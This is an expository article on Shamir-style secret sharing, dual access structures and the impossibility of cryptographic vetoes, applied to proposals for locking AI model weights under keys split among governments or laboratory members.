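# Dual access structures and why cryptographic keys cannot directly enforce a halt

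## What key holders can and cannot do

Secret sharing is a cryptographic technique for dividing a secret, usually a key, into shares given to several holders. Certain groups of holders can recover the secret by combining their shares, while every other group learns nothing about it. Adi Shamir and G. R. Blakley independently published the first schemes in 1979. The access structure is the list of all groups able to use the key, and each group on it is an authorizing coalition. A blocking coalition is a group whose joint refusal leaves everyone else unable to use the key, and the dual access structure is the list of all blocking coalitions.

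Several writers on AI governance have proposed putting powerful AI models under keys of this kind, held by governments or other institutions. Part of the appeal is the prospect that a model will not run if enough holders object. Whether shares of a key can ensure this depends on what a key does, which is narrower than "control" suggests.

### Keys, encryption and signatures

A cryptographic key is a long number that lets a computer perform an operation nobody can feasibly perform without it. One such operation is decryption, which unscrambles an encrypted file. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), a paper on guarding AI models that run on small devices, describes a typical arrangement. An attacker can easily get hold of the encrypted model, for instance when it arrives from the distributor. The attacker cannot get the key, because the device derives it from another key that only a protected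 area of the processor can read. Encryption therefore prevents the attacker from reading the file, but not from destroying it.

To create a digital signature, the signer uses a secret key to compute a string of digits that fits one particular message. Anyone with the matching key, which the signer publishes, can check the fit, and the check fails if even one character of the message changes. Engineers can therefore build a machine that ignores any program or permission without a valid signature. In the same small-device design, the operating system verifies the signature on the protected program that runs the model, so an attacker cannot substitute one of their own.

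### Dividing a key into shares

In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), Shamir notes that a single copy of a key in one guarded place is hard to steal, but one computer breakdown or sudden death can lose it for good. Extra copies protect against loss but make theft easier. Shamir also quotes a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. This takes 462 ordinary padlocks, one for each possible group of five that must be kept out, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

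Shamir's solution needs only one number per person. Suppose the secret is 5, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The person setting up the scheme chooses a line that has height 5 at x = 0 and a random slope, say 3, which gives y = 5 + 3x. Holders 1, 2 and 3 receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. The person who set up the scheme then destroys the record of the line. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can reconstruct it and find its height at x = 0, which is the secret. For instance, holders 1 and 3 see a rise of 6 over a distance of 2, so the slope is 3 and the secret is 8 − 3 = 5.

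One holder alone has a single point. Lines can pass through a point at any angle, so the line might have started from any height, and the holder seems to know nothing. With ordinary whole numbers this is not quite true. Holder 2 knows that 11 equals the secret plus twice the slope, and can conclude that the secret is odd. Shamir closes such leaks by doing the sums on a clock face with a prime number of hours. On a clock with 13 hours the three shares become 8, 11 and 1, because 14 wraps round to 1. Now every secret from 0 to 12 fits holder 2's share with exactly one slope. A secret of 4 would go with a slope of 10, for example, since 4 + 20 = 24, which is 11 on this clock. The dealer chose the slope at random, so all thirteen secrets remain equally likely, and no computer, however fast, can narrow them down. (The guarantee covers the shares. The encryption or signature that the key serves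 rests on its own mathematics.)

For larger thresholds, the dealer uses curves instead of lines. Three points determine a parabola, four determine a cubic, and so on, which lets the dealer choose how many holders must combine their points. When the key permits a model to run, that number is the approval threshold, written t.

Shamir gives the example of a company that signs its cheques digitally and requires three executives for every signature. Each executive carries a card with one share. The signing device accepts any three cards, assembles a temporary copy of the signing key, signs, and destroys the copy. A dishonest executive therefore needs two accomplices to forge a signature. Some cards can also hold more shares than others. If the president's card holds three and each vice-president's holds two, the president can sign alone, and a vice-president needs only one colleague.

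Shamir noted that requiring everyone's consent would give each member a veto, which could paralyse the group. A well-chosen threshold instead gives any sufficiently large majority the authority to act and "any sufficiently large minority the power to block". In the cheque example, the minority can block the next cheque but not cheques that the company has already signed.

### Why adding a member never takes the key away

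Access structures can be more irregular than "any t of n". Beimel, Tassa and Weinreb set out the standard definitions in *Characterizing Ideal Weighted Threshold Secret Sharing* and credit Ito, Saito and Nishizeki with the generalisation. A scheme must be correct, meaning that every authorizing coalition can reconstruct the secret from its shares, and private, meaning that the shares of any other group have the same probability distribution whatever the secret is.

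The list of authorizing coalitions must also be monotone, meaning that if a group is on it, so is every larger group that contains it. The larger group can always ignore the extra shares and do what the smaller group would have done.

A holder opposes the use of a key by withholding a share, but this works only if too few holders remain to recover the key. In a 2-of-3 scheme, suppose holders 1 and 2 want to use the key and holder 3 objects. The first two holders' shares are enough to recover it, whether or not holder 3 contributes the third.

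### What a key can gate in an AI system

The model weights are the part of an AI system most worth locking. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, defines them as the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour and capture what it has learned. Developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars producing the weights of a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Copying them costs almost nothing by comparison, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's help.

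A key can control the decryption of those weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism called model locking, in which chips encrypt the weights during training and the model stays unusable outside approved environments until an oversight body grants the key. In a more advanced version, several parties must authorize decryption jointly, which can be done by giving each party a share of the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a variant in which only chips named in advance hold the means to decrypt and run the model. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that model locking restrains outsiders and premature release, but the laboratory that trained the model can still misuse it internally.

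Encrypted weights are ordinarily decrypted to run the model, and the machine's operator can then read them in memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) deals with confidential computing hardware, which prevents this by keeping the weights encrypted on the links between chips and in the graphics processors' memory. This technology already exists, and the study treats how much it slows computation as the open issue. Engineers have yet to develop a tamper-proof "secure weight module", a device built specifically to protect weights. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society what AI security most needed. Wider use of confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and the secure weight module ranked eighth.

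A key can also sign a licence for chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the chips for a large training run should start working only after all parties have approved the job cryptographically. He compares this to distributing a veto, but the veto applies only to starting the run. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chip licences that lapse unless an authority extends them, so a refusal can also affect chips already in use.

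The last act is signing a release. The members' joint signature could be required to open a model to customers or publish its weights. Approval matters most for publication, which cannot be undone, so a member who wants to stop it has to do so beforehand. Hosting sites can remove a model from their pages, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes such releases as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close it again.

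### Fifteen members who want a brake

Decrypting, licensing and releasing are acts that someone performs at a definite moment, so a key can be a precondition for each. A halt is the absence of an act: the model is no longer computing, and no combination of shares can directly produce that state. Members who want a halt can refuse to supply shares for whatever comes next. They can also use a key to sign a stop order, but the order works only if it reaches the machines and they are set up to act on it.

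A joint AI laboratory might have 15 member states, each holding one share of the key that permits the laboratory's model to run. The founders worry that a majority may continue with a model that a few members have good reason to think dangerous, so they want any 4 members to be able to halt it. The halting threshold, h, is the number of holders whose refusal is enough to halt the model, so here h = 4.

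Nobody has built such a laboratory, but a similar idea has been published. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, outlines an international project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. If the technology allows, each of the nine founding countries would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them (six) would have to agree to decryption. Forethought's newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, names Shamir's scheme as one way to do this.

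MacAskill proposes that the data centres also have kill switches, which the leaders of all the founding members could access, to guard against the United States seizing the facilities once the project succeeds. MacAskill concedes that the United States might well refuse this, and a footnote offers a milder arrangement in which each founding member owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own at any time. The whole note is presented as work in progress, so the details deserve little weight, but both versions rely on control over the machines for a halt and use the key shares only to control decryption.

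The founders of the 15-member laboratory want their key shares both to authorise running the model and to let any 4 members block it. For 4 refusals to suffice, the approval threshold must be 12, because when k of n members must approve, blocking takes n − k + 1 refusals. A threshold of 4 would let any 4 members run the model over the objections of the other 11. Requiring 12 approvals has significant consequences for everyday operation, since routine use of the key also needs 12 shares. But no choice of threshold can ensure that a model already running in several data centres stops when 4 members withhold their shares.

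Proofs can settle the question about thresholds. A theorem about shares holds whoever the members are, but it covers only who can use a key, not what a machine does afterwards. Chip designs can show that it is possible to build a processor that stops unless it receives fresh approval, though not that anyone will install it or that its owner won't defeat it. Calculations on proposed agreements show which coalitions a voting rule would empower, but how governments would use that power is a matter of judgment. Some working systems outside AI already stop when consent expires or enough participants object. They provide evidence from real refusals and breakdowns, although they are imperfect analogies for AI. The evidence closest to the founders' problem comes from stop orders in AI laboratories and in law, where one can examine who had the authority to give the order, whether anyone obeyed, and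 how long it took.

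## How approving and blocking coalitions determine each other

When the founders of the 15-member laboratory choose which coalitions can approve a run of the model, they also determine which coalitions can block one, and vice versa. A short proof shows that this holds for every rule, including rules that treat members unequally.

### Turning one list into the other

Let Γ stand for the access structure. In *Secret sharing and duality*, Csirmaz (2019) defines the dual access structure, written here as Γ*, as the set of all coalitions B for which the holders outside B are not authorized under Γ. These are the blocking coalitions, since only the outsiders' shares are left when the members of B withhold theirs.

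In the 2-of-3 scheme, for example, the blocking coalitions are the three pairs and the full trio.

Taking the dual twice returns the original access structure Γ. A coalition B is in the dual of Γ* exactly when the holders outside B cannot block under Γ. Those holders cannot block exactly when the remaining holders, the members of B, are authorized, which means that B is in Γ. Founders who begin by listing the coalitions that should be able to block can therefore recover the only approval rule that produces that list.

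An equivalent and often quicker test is that a coalition blocks exactly when it has at least one member in every authorizing coalition. If it has no member in some authorizing coalition, that second coalition can use the key without it. Conversely, if the people outside the first coalition can use the key, they form an authorizing coalition that contains none of its members.

The definition also pairs the two lists off. A coalition can approve exactly when everyone else, acting together, cannot block. Each coalition that the founders add to the approving list therefore removes one from the blocking list, and the two lists together always have as many entries as there are coalitions. Fifteen members can form 32,768 coalitions, counting the empty one. If approval takes 12 members, 576 coalitions can approve and the other 32,192 entries are on the blocking list. (A coalition that can do both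 appears on both lists.)

### Thresholds for equal holders

Suppose each of n holders has one share and any t of them can use the key. If b holders refuse, n − b remain. The refusal works when too few remain, which means n − b < t, or b > n − t. The smallest whole number greater than n − t is n − t + 1, so the halting threshold is

h = n − t + 1, or equivalently t = n − h + 1.

The approval and blocking thresholds always add up to n + 1, so lowering one by 1 raises the other by 1. With n = 15 and a blocking threshold of h = 4, the laboratory's approval threshold is 12.

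| Halting threshold (h) | Approval threshold (t) | Group sizes that can block but not approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1 to 14 |
| 2 | 14 | 2 to 13 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 to 11 |
| 8 | 8 | none |
| 15 | 1 | none |

If the founders require that every group of 4 can block, then any coalition that can approve must have at least 12 of the 15 members, whatever access structure they adopt. If some coalition of 11 could approve, the 4 members outside it would be unable to block.

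The formula applies to accidental losses as well as refusals. If 4 of the 15 shares are permanently lost, the other 11 members can never use the key again.

### Unequal shares

Some institutions give members different numbers of shares. Let W be the total number of shares and q the quota, the number needed to use the key. A coalition holding w shares blocks when W − w < q, which for whole shares means w ≥ W − q + 1. This is the earlier formula with shares in place of people.

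A low signing quota makes blocking very hard, as in Shamir's example of a company where signing a cheque takes three shares. Suppose the president has three shares, two vice-presidents have two each and four other executives have one each. The total is 11, so blocking takes 11 − 3 + 1 = 9 shares. The president's six colleagues together hold only 8, so they cannot stop the president from signing a cheque. The president, with only 3 shares, cannot stop the two vice-presidents from signing one either.

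### Rules that depend on who the members are

Suppose a key has four holders, A, B, C and D. A and B can use it together, and so can A, C and D. These are the minimal authorizing coalitions, since neither can use the key if a member drops out. Which groups can block its use?

A blocking group needs a member from each of the two coalitions. A belongs to both, so A can block alone. A group without A must include B, the only other member of the first coalition, and either C or D from the second. The minimal blocking coalitions are therefore {A}, {B, C} and {B, D}. C and D cannot block together, because A and B can proceed without them.

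Writing the rule as a formula gives the same answer faster. The key works when

A AND (B OR (C AND D)).

Swapping every AND with OR gives the condition for blocking:

A OR (B AND (C OR D)).

In the new formula, each letter means that its holder refuses. Swapping AND and OR works because an AND condition fails if either part fails, while an OR condition fails only if both do. *The topology of simple games* (2025) describes this as a general feature of duality, which exchanges sums and products, the algebraic counterparts of OR and AND.

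Weights can reproduce this particular rule. If A has 3 shares, B has 2, and C and D have 1 each, then exactly the same coalitions can approve with a quota of 5. The shares total 7, so a coalition needs 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 shares to block. A has enough alone, and B has enough with either C or D.

Other rules cannot be expressed as weighted votes. Suppose the laboratory adds a panel of three inspectors, and a run needs approval from at least 8 of the 15 states and at least 2 of the 3 inspectors. Eight states can block an 8-of-15 vote, and two inspectors can block a 2-of-3 vote. The AND in the approval rule becomes an OR in the blocking rule, so a run is blocked if 8 states or 2 inspectors refuse.

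Weights cannot express this rule. States 1 to 8 with inspectors 1 and 2 can approve, and so can states 8 to 15 with inspectors 2 and 3. If the first coalition trades inspector 1 for the second's state 15, the first has nine states but only one inspector, and the second has all three inspectors but only seven states, so neither can approve. If approval depended on meeting a quota of weight, the coalitions' combined weight would be at least twice the quota before the trade and less than twice the quota afterwards, which is impossible because a trade between them leaves their combined weight unchanged.

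With the panel, the founders can let very few inspectors block without requiring 12 states to approve, but four dissenting states still cannot block. The inspectors must also take part in every approval, so wide agreement is still needed, but now within the panel.

### Deadlock and rival approvals

Suppose the approval threshold is 12 and the laboratory's members split 9 to 6 over a new run. The nine cannot approve it and the six cannot approve an alternative, so the key goes unused. This deadlock arises whenever both sides have at least 4 members, because each can then block the other. In general, coalitions of size h to t − 1 can block but cannot approve.

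*The Complexity of Testing Properties of Simple Games* (2008) calls a rule that allows deadlock "weak" and explains that such a rule has too few winning coalitions. Adding enough winning coalitions removes the possibility of deadlock. For the laboratory, this means lowering the approval threshold, which raises the halting threshold by the same amount.

Setting the approval threshold too low causes the opposite problem. If any 4 members could approve, states 1 to 4 could license one version of the model while states 5 to 8 licensed another. To rule out rival approvals, the founders can check that every authorizing coalition is also a blocking coalition. This holds exactly when no two separate groups can both approve.

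Every authorizing coalition blocks exactly when any two authorizing coalitions share at least one member. A coalition blocks if the holders outside it cannot use the key. If every authorizing coalition blocks, then the holders outside it cannot use the key, and neither can any smaller group of them, so no second coalition can authorize without sharing a member with the first. If some authorizing coalition does not block, the holders outside it can use the key, so they form a second authorizing coalition that shares no members with the first.

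When holders are equal, every authorizing coalition can also block if t is at least h, that is, if t is more than half of n. The laboratory's threshold of 12 out of 15 easily meets this condition. Any two groups of 12 members share at least 9, so two rival proposals could both be approved only if at least 9 states approved both.

Computer scientists use the same property to keep copies of data consistent. Beaver and Wool, in *Quorum-Based Secure Multi-party Computation*, define a quorum system as a collection of groups in which every two share a member. If an operation needs a quorum's consent, the shared member helps prevent two groups from acting without coordination, for example by each committing a different new value to a database. They note that requiring more than half of the members, or more than half of their total weight, produces a quorum system.

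A rule avoids both deadlock and rival approvals when it is self-dual, meaning that the authorizing coalitions and the blocking coalitions are the same. Whenever the holders split into two camps, exactly one camp can then use the key. If each holder has one share, this requires t = h, and since t + h = n + 1, t must be (n + 1)/2. This is a whole number only when n is odd, in which case it is a simple majority, such as 2 of 3 or 8 of 15. With 14 members, a threshold of 8 lets any 7 block, so a 7–7 split is a deadlock. Giving the chair a second share brings the total to 15, which makes the threshold of 8 self-dual.

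The founders therefore cannot set a halting threshold of 4 without some deadlock. With 15 equal members, only a threshold of 8 avoids both problems, and the four worried states would then need four more to join them.

Game theorists studied these structures decades before the first secret sharing schemes. Shapley (1954), in *Simple Games*, examined games in which every coalition either wins or has no power, and listed all such games with up to four players. An access structure is a game of this kind, in which a coalition wins if it can use the key. The winning coalitions of the dual game are the blocking coalitions of the original. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already called self-dual games "constant-sum", according to *A geometric and combinatorial view of weighted voting* (2011). Researchers in several fields have since given self-duality other names, and Beaver and Wool list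 "non-dominated coterie" and "ultrafilter" among them.

### A second key for the blocking coalitions

Adding members to a blocking coalition never stops it from blocking, because fewer outsiders remain. The dual is therefore monotone and can itself serve as an access structure. A dealer can create a second, unrelated key and divide it so that exactly the coalitions able to block the first key can use the second. They might use it to sign stop orders.

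This is easy for the 15-member laboratory. The dealer runs Shamir's scheme twice, with a threshold of 12 for the approval key and 4 for the second key, and gives each member one number from each run. Three separate groups of 4 could then each use the second key independently. This would be alarming for an approval key, but it matters less if members can only use the key to order a stop.

The rule for A, B, C and D, "A AND (B OR (C AND D))", shows how the construction works when the number of approvers needed depends on who they are. Suppose the approval key is 5 and addition wraps around at 13, as on a 13-hour clock. The dealer implements an AND by splitting a value into random numbers that add up to it, and an OR by giving the same value to both sides. The dealer first splits 5 into 2 for A and 3 for "B OR (C AND D)". B receives the 3 directly, and C and D receive 10 and 6, which add up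 to 16, or 3 on this clock. A and B can now compute 2 + 3 = 5, and A, C and D can compute 2 + 10 + 6 = 18, which is also 5 on this clock.

For the second key, the swapped formula is "A OR (B AND (C OR D))". If this key is 7, A receives 7. The dealer splits another copy of 7 into 11, which goes to B, and 9, which goes to both C and D. These add up to 20, which is 7 on this clock. B can recover the key with either C or D, but C and D can't recover it together because they hold the same random number.

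Every holder has one number for each key. Swapping AND and OR in the formula changes which numbers the dealer hands out, but not how many, because each holder still appears once.

This is an instance of a general result about linear schemes, in which every share is a sum of fixed multiples of the secret and of random numbers. Shamir's scheme and the two schemes for A, B, C and D are all linear. Csirmaz compares schemes by the size of their largest share relative to the secret, and proves that the best linear scheme for an access structure and the best one for its dual are equal by this measure. So if the dealer uses linear schemes, the second key requires no larger shares than the first.

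Shamir's scheme shows part of the reason. Holders recover the secret by multiplying each share by a fixed number and adding the results. In the earlier 2-of-3 example, the first two shares were 8 and 11, and 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. The multipliers 2, −1 and 0 form a recipe with one entry per holder. *Quantum Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* (2026) describes the properties of the full set of such recipes, including those that produce a multiple of the secret or zero. Any n − t + 1 entries of a recipe determine all the others. A dealer can therefore choose a recipe at random, give each holder one entry, and treat the sum of the entries as a new secret. Recovering this secret takes n − t + 1 holders, which is the halting threshold. The entries of a recipe for the first secret thus serve as shares of the second, and each entry is no larger than an original share.

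### Whether the dual always costs the same

Cryptographers do not know whether this equality extends to schemes that are not linear. Csirmaz calls this a long-standing open problem and suspects that the answer is no. An access structure is called ideal if some scheme for it has shares no larger than the secret. Even in this simplest case, nobody has proved that the dual of every ideal structure is ideal.

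Csirmaz did settle the question under a slightly looser definition of secret sharing, which lets an authorizing coalition have a negligible chance of failing to recover the secret and lets other groups learn a negligible amount about it. Under this definition, one access structure with 174 participants needs shares no larger than the secret, but its dual needs larger ones.

The argument starts from Tarik Kaced's example of five random quantities, each either 0 or 1. Information theorists measure how much uncertainty each group of such quantities contains, and a certain combination of these measurements can never be negative for any real collection. For Kaced's example, the combination is about 0.108. Transforming the measurements into those that a dual would need gives about −0.072, so no real collection can have them. Csirmaz scales the example up, rounds it to whole numbers and splits it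 into 175 equal pieces. One piece becomes the secret and the other 174 become the participants' shares.

Bogdanov (2023), in *Csirmaz's Duality Conjecture and Threshold Secret Sharing*, looked for a gap in the exact model by studying the smallest possible secret, a single bit. For larger secrets, Shamir's scheme already makes the shares as small as the secret for both t-of-n and its dual, (n − t + 1)-of-n. For a single bit, it is harder to determine how many different values a share must be able to take. Bogdanov conjectures that this number is always the same for the two thresholds.

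Bogdanov proves the conjecture when t = 2, where the 2-of-n and (n − 1)-of-n thresholds both need shares with exactly n possible values. In the 2-of-n scheme, the dealer shares a 0 by giving everyone the same random symbol out of n, and shares a 1 by giving everyone a different symbol, in a randomly rotated order. Any two holders can recover the bit by checking whether their symbols match, while one holder sees only a random symbol. The matching scheme for n − 1 holders is much harder to construct. Beyond t = 2, small cases remained open. For 3-of-6 and 4-of-6, Bogdanov could show only that each needs between 5 and 7 values.

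Another possible sign of a gap came from Applebaum and Nir's *Upslices, Downslices, and Secret-Sharing with Complexity of 1.5n*. In 2021 they proved that at least one of three large gaps in share size must exist. One was between some access structures and their duals, and another was between linear and non-linear schemes, with non-linear schemes needing smaller shares in the worst case. Nir (2026), in *Resolving the Complexity of Linear Secret Sharing*, has now proved that this second gap exists, using a construction that emerged from conversations with the AI models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Because the 2021 theorem requires only one of the three gaps, it no longer gives reason to expect a gap between duals.

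Other work from 2026 has narrowed the search for an ideal structure whose dual is not ideal. In *Ideal Secret Sharing Schemes over Small Domains*, Beimel, Ben-Efraim and colleagues (2026) proved that if an access structure has an ideal scheme in which the secret and the shares take only 4 or only 6 possible values, it also has an ideal linear scheme. Kalantari and Khazaei (2026) independently proved the result for 4 values in *Four-Entropic Matroids Are Quaternary* and extended it to 5 in *Five-Entropic Matroids Are Quinary*. Earlier researchers had proved it for 2 and 3. Since the dual of a structure with an ideal linear scheme is also ideal, any ideal scheme for a structure whose dual is not ideal must use at least 7 values. Whether such a structure exists was still an open question in November 2026.

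The laboratory's founders can avoid these difficulties by using linear schemes. Nir also proves that every access structure for n holders has a linear scheme in which no share exceeds 2^(⌈n/2⌉ − 1) + 1 numbers the size of the secret, where ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. For 15 members the limit is 129 numbers. With a typical 256-bit key, each member's share would therefore be at most about four kilobytes, however complicated the rule. The same limit holds for a second key built on the dual, so storage will not restrict which coalitions the founders can allow to block.

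### Withholding a share and stopping a machine

These proofs guarantee that 11 members of the laboratory cannot sign a new licence while the other 4 refuse, provided nobody has kept a complete copy of the key. They do not cover a licence that 12 members signed last month, or weights that a data centre has already decrypted. A refusal therefore cannot stop the model until its machines next need the key.

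## Attempts to build shares that vote no

In an ordinary threshold scheme, absent members count the same as objectors. The founders of the 15-member laboratory might prefer a rule that counts objections separately. For instance, a run could go ahead if at least 8 members vote yes and fewer than 4 vote no. Eight yes votes, three no votes and four absences would then be enough for a run, but would not meet a threshold of 12.

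In *How to Say "No"*, a paper for the cryptography conference EUROCRYPT '89, Albrecht Beutelspacher asked whether shares could enforce such a rule. Beutelspacher used projective geometry, the study of how points, lines and planes meet, to build threshold schemes in which a large enough minority could forbid everyone else to reconstruct the secret. By 1993 cryptographers had also used error-correcting codes to derive a veto from Shamir's scheme.

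### Yes shares and no shares

Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (1996) gives the textbook account. Fifty people share a secret that any 10 of them can reconstruct, but any 20 should be able to prevent the rest from doing so. Each person receives a yes share and a no share, and submits one of them. The secret can be reconstructed if at least 10 people submit yes shares and fewer than 20 submit no shares.

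This looks like a large improvement on ordinary sharing, where blocking takes 50 − 10 + 1 = 41 refusals with 50 equal holders and an approval threshold of 10, compared with Schneier's 20.

The rule avoids the formula because it is not monotone. Ten yes voters can open the secret, but the same ten together with 20 no voters cannot. *Secret Sharing Schemes Based on Error-Correcting Codes* (Kässer, 2016) gives another non-monotone rule, in which a group may use the secret only if it includes at least as many people from one camp as from another, so adding too many people from the second camp disqualifies the group.

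### How an extra share can spoil the result

Kässer describes a geometric scheme by Schulze that shows how adding a share can hide a secret. In its simplest form, the dealer draws a public line and picks one point on it as the secret. The dealer then draws a hidden line that crosses the public one at that point, and gives A and B one point each on the hidden line. Together, A and B can find the secret by drawing the line through their points and seeing where it crosses the public line.

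C, who is supposed to spoil the result, receives three points that do not lie on one line. The reconstruction procedure finds the smallest flat space containing all the submitted points, then finds where that space meets the public line. For A and B alone, the space is the hidden line, which meets the public line only at the secret. Adding C's points expands the space to the whole plane, which contains every point of the public line, so the procedure can no longer single out the secret.

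Larger groups need more dimensions. Schulze's construction handles each authorizing coalition separately, so even the laboratory's plain 12-of-15 rule, which has 576 authorizing coalitions, would need 7,625 dimensions. Shamir's scheme needs one number per member for the same rule.

Error-correcting codes offer a more efficient way to build shares that vote no. Such a code adds redundant numbers to a message so that a reader can repair it if a few numbers are damaged. Reed–Solomon codes, which protect the data on CDs and in QR codes, treat the message as a curve and record the curve's height at several places. As Kässer recounts, McEliece and Sarwate noticed that Shamir's shares are such a list of heights. A false share is therefore a damaged number, and enough false shares will make the repair fail.

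Suppose five holders now share the line y = 5 + 3x from the earlier example. On the 13-hour clock their shares are 8, 11, 1, 4 and 7, and the secret is still 5. All five must submit a number to a machine, which accepts a line only if it passes through at least four of the five points. A holder votes no by submitting a false number. If only one does so, four true points remain and the machine finds the secret.

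If holders 4 and 5 both vote no, the true line passes through only three of the points. Any other line passes through at most one of the three true points, and so through at most three points in all, so the machine rejects every line. Two objectors have blocked a secret that any two holders can reconstruct, although by the formula for five equal holders, blocking takes four.

But holders 1 and 2 still have the numbers 8 and 11, so they can compute 2 × 8 − 11 = 5 at home whether or not anyone votes no. Even the machine has received three true points, so with different instructions it could look for a line through any three points and would usually find the secret. A and B can likewise draw their line on a fresh sheet and leave out C's points.

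Kässer calls Schulze's scheme perfect, meaning that unauthorized groups learn nothing from their shares. That holds only if the group uses every share it has in the prescribed procedure. A, B and C together are unauthorized, yet they hold the two points that reveal the secret. Kässer makes the same objection to non-monotone rules in general, and adds that members of an unauthorized group have little reason to prevent reconstruction. If they all want the secret, the surplus members can withhold their shares while the others reconstruct it.

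### Why more shares cannot mean less knowledge

Information theory turns this objection into an inequality. Let S be the secret, "yes" the yes shares of some coalition and "no" the no shares of the objectors. H measures uncertainty in bits, and the vertical bar means "given", so H(S | yes) is the average uncertainty about the secret that remains for someone who knows the yes shares. Then

H(S | yes, no) ≤ H(S | yes).

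Somebody who knows both the yes shares and the no shares is on average no more uncertain about the secret than somebody who knows only the yes shares. The difference in their uncertainty is the information about the secret that the no shares add to the yes shares, which is never negative.

In the five-holder example, 13 secrets are equally likely, so there are about 3.7 bits of uncertainty. One true share does not reduce that uncertainty, but two reduce it to zero, and nothing received afterwards can increase it.

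Once the yes shares determine the secret, no further information can make it uncertain. In other cases, a particular piece of news can make someone less sure, even though news never increases uncertainty on average. A doctor who is 90 per cent confident of a diagnosis may be only 50 per cent confident after a surprising test result. But when the yes shares determine the secret, the average uncertainty is zero, and since uncertainty is never negative, it must be zero in every case.

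The inequality holds however the dealer makes the shares, so it also covers the schemes that Ogata and Kurosawa study in *Some Basic Properties of General Nonperfect Secret Sharing Schemes*, which give up perfection so that shares can be shorter. Assuming limited computing power doesn't make a veto possible either. If eight members can compute the key from their shares in a second, they can still do so after four objectors publish extra numbers, because they can ignore those numbers.

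A designer might respond by making eight yes votes useless until each of the other seven members has also handed in either an objection or a statement that they have none. This stops the eight from acting in private. But any member can now block by handing in nothing. This gives everyone the veto that Shamir warned could paralyse a group, and an absent member again has the same effect as an objector.

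Each member's yes shares, no shares and any other material can be regarded as one large share. A group's combined shares either determine the secret or do not, and adding members never makes the group less able to determine it. The list of groups able to use the key is therefore still monotone, so the relation between approving and blocking coalitions applies to it. The founders still need an approval threshold of 12 if any 4 members are to be able to block. In Schneier's example, any 10 people's yes shares suffice, so stopping a determined group still takes 41 people.

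### What Obana and Kurosawa proved

In *Veto is Impossible in Secret Sharing Schemes*, Obana and Kurosawa (1996) considered schemes with the capability Beutelspacher had described seven years earlier, in which qualified minorities can prevent any other set of participants from reconstructing the secret. They proved that no such scheme exists unless one assumes that the machine doing the reconstruction is trustworthy.

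The title is broader than the result. In ordinary schemes, a minority can block by withholding its shares if the others then have too few. The impossibility must therefore concern the extra power that "no" shares were meant to give, which is to stop people who already have enough shares. The condition about the machine matters just as much, because it identifies the only setting where a negative vote can work.

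### The machine that counts the votes

Schneier had conceded that nothing in the original example prevents enough yes voters from "going off in a corner" and reconstructing the secret without the others, provided they know who is on their side. But Schneier also noted that the scheme works when everyone submits their shares to a central computer. A defender of negative votes can fairly reply that many institutions would use one anyway, since companies do not normally let directors assemble the signing key privately.

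This defence works only if the holders cannot use their shares anywhere else. Kässer describes a way to ensure this using a trusted party called a combiner. The dealer encrypts every share before handing it out and gives the decryption keys only to the combiner. When a group wants to act, its members send their encrypted shares to the combiner, which decrypts them, applies the reconstruction rule and passes the result to the device that carries out the action. The members never see their own true shares or the secret, so they can reuse the same shares.

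Yes voters now gain nothing by meeting privately, since they can pool only encrypted shares. Kässer concludes that participants can no longer make their own arrangements during reconstruction, but this holds only if the combiner notifies all 15 members, gives them time to answer and does not proceed before the deadline. Otherwise, the eight members who want a run can send in their yes shares before the objectors hear of it. The combiner must also be able to tell a genuine no vote from a forged one, or a single member could block any run by casting four no votes.

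These safeguards make the rule of 8 "yes" votes and fewer than 4 "no" votes enforceable, but they also make the "no" shares unnecessary. The combiner could instead hold the complete signing key and accept 15 digitally signed yes-or-no ballots. If its program counts the ballots and signs a licence only when the rule permits, the same coalitions can approve or block a licence. If someone changes the program to discard "no" votes, the objectors lose their veto even if all the shares are unchanged.

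Secret sharing still protects the secret against outsiders in such a system, because a thief who steals Kässer's combiner obtains the decryption keys but not the encrypted shares. It does not protect objectors if the combiner works with the yes voters, because together they have everything needed to reconstruct the secret.

The founders could try to avoid dependence on one machine by using multiparty computation, a family of protocols that let several parties calculate a result without showing one another their private inputs. In principle, the 15 members could jointly count the votes and sign the licence on their own computers, with the signing key divided among them. But some number of members must then be able to complete the calculation. If 8 can, those 8 can agree to run a different calculation that leaves out the no votes. If it takes 12, the system has the same threshold the founders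 hoped to avoid.

The founders can combine a low veto threshold with a low approval threshold only by trusting something other than the shares, such as an institution that operates the combiner or a chip that its owner cannot reprogram. Objectors then need to inspect the machine, including who can alter its software and whether another copy of the key exists outside it.

### Making a private meeting punishable

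Even if a coalition with enough shares cannot be stopped from using them, it may be possible to penalize it. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) point out in *Secret Sharing with Snitching* that the dealer in a normal scheme cannot find out that the holders have colluded, let alone prove it. They designed a scheme in which any successful early reconstruction of the secret gives at least one colluder evidence against another.

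Their main examples are secrets that should become public later, such as sealed auction bids or an embargoed document. The dealer sets up a judge, typically a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The dealer distributes the shares only after the holders have deposited money with the judge. If the judge receives a valid proof against a holder before the permitted date, it confiscates that holder's deposit. If the holders have reputations to lose, a public notice board can replace the blockchain.

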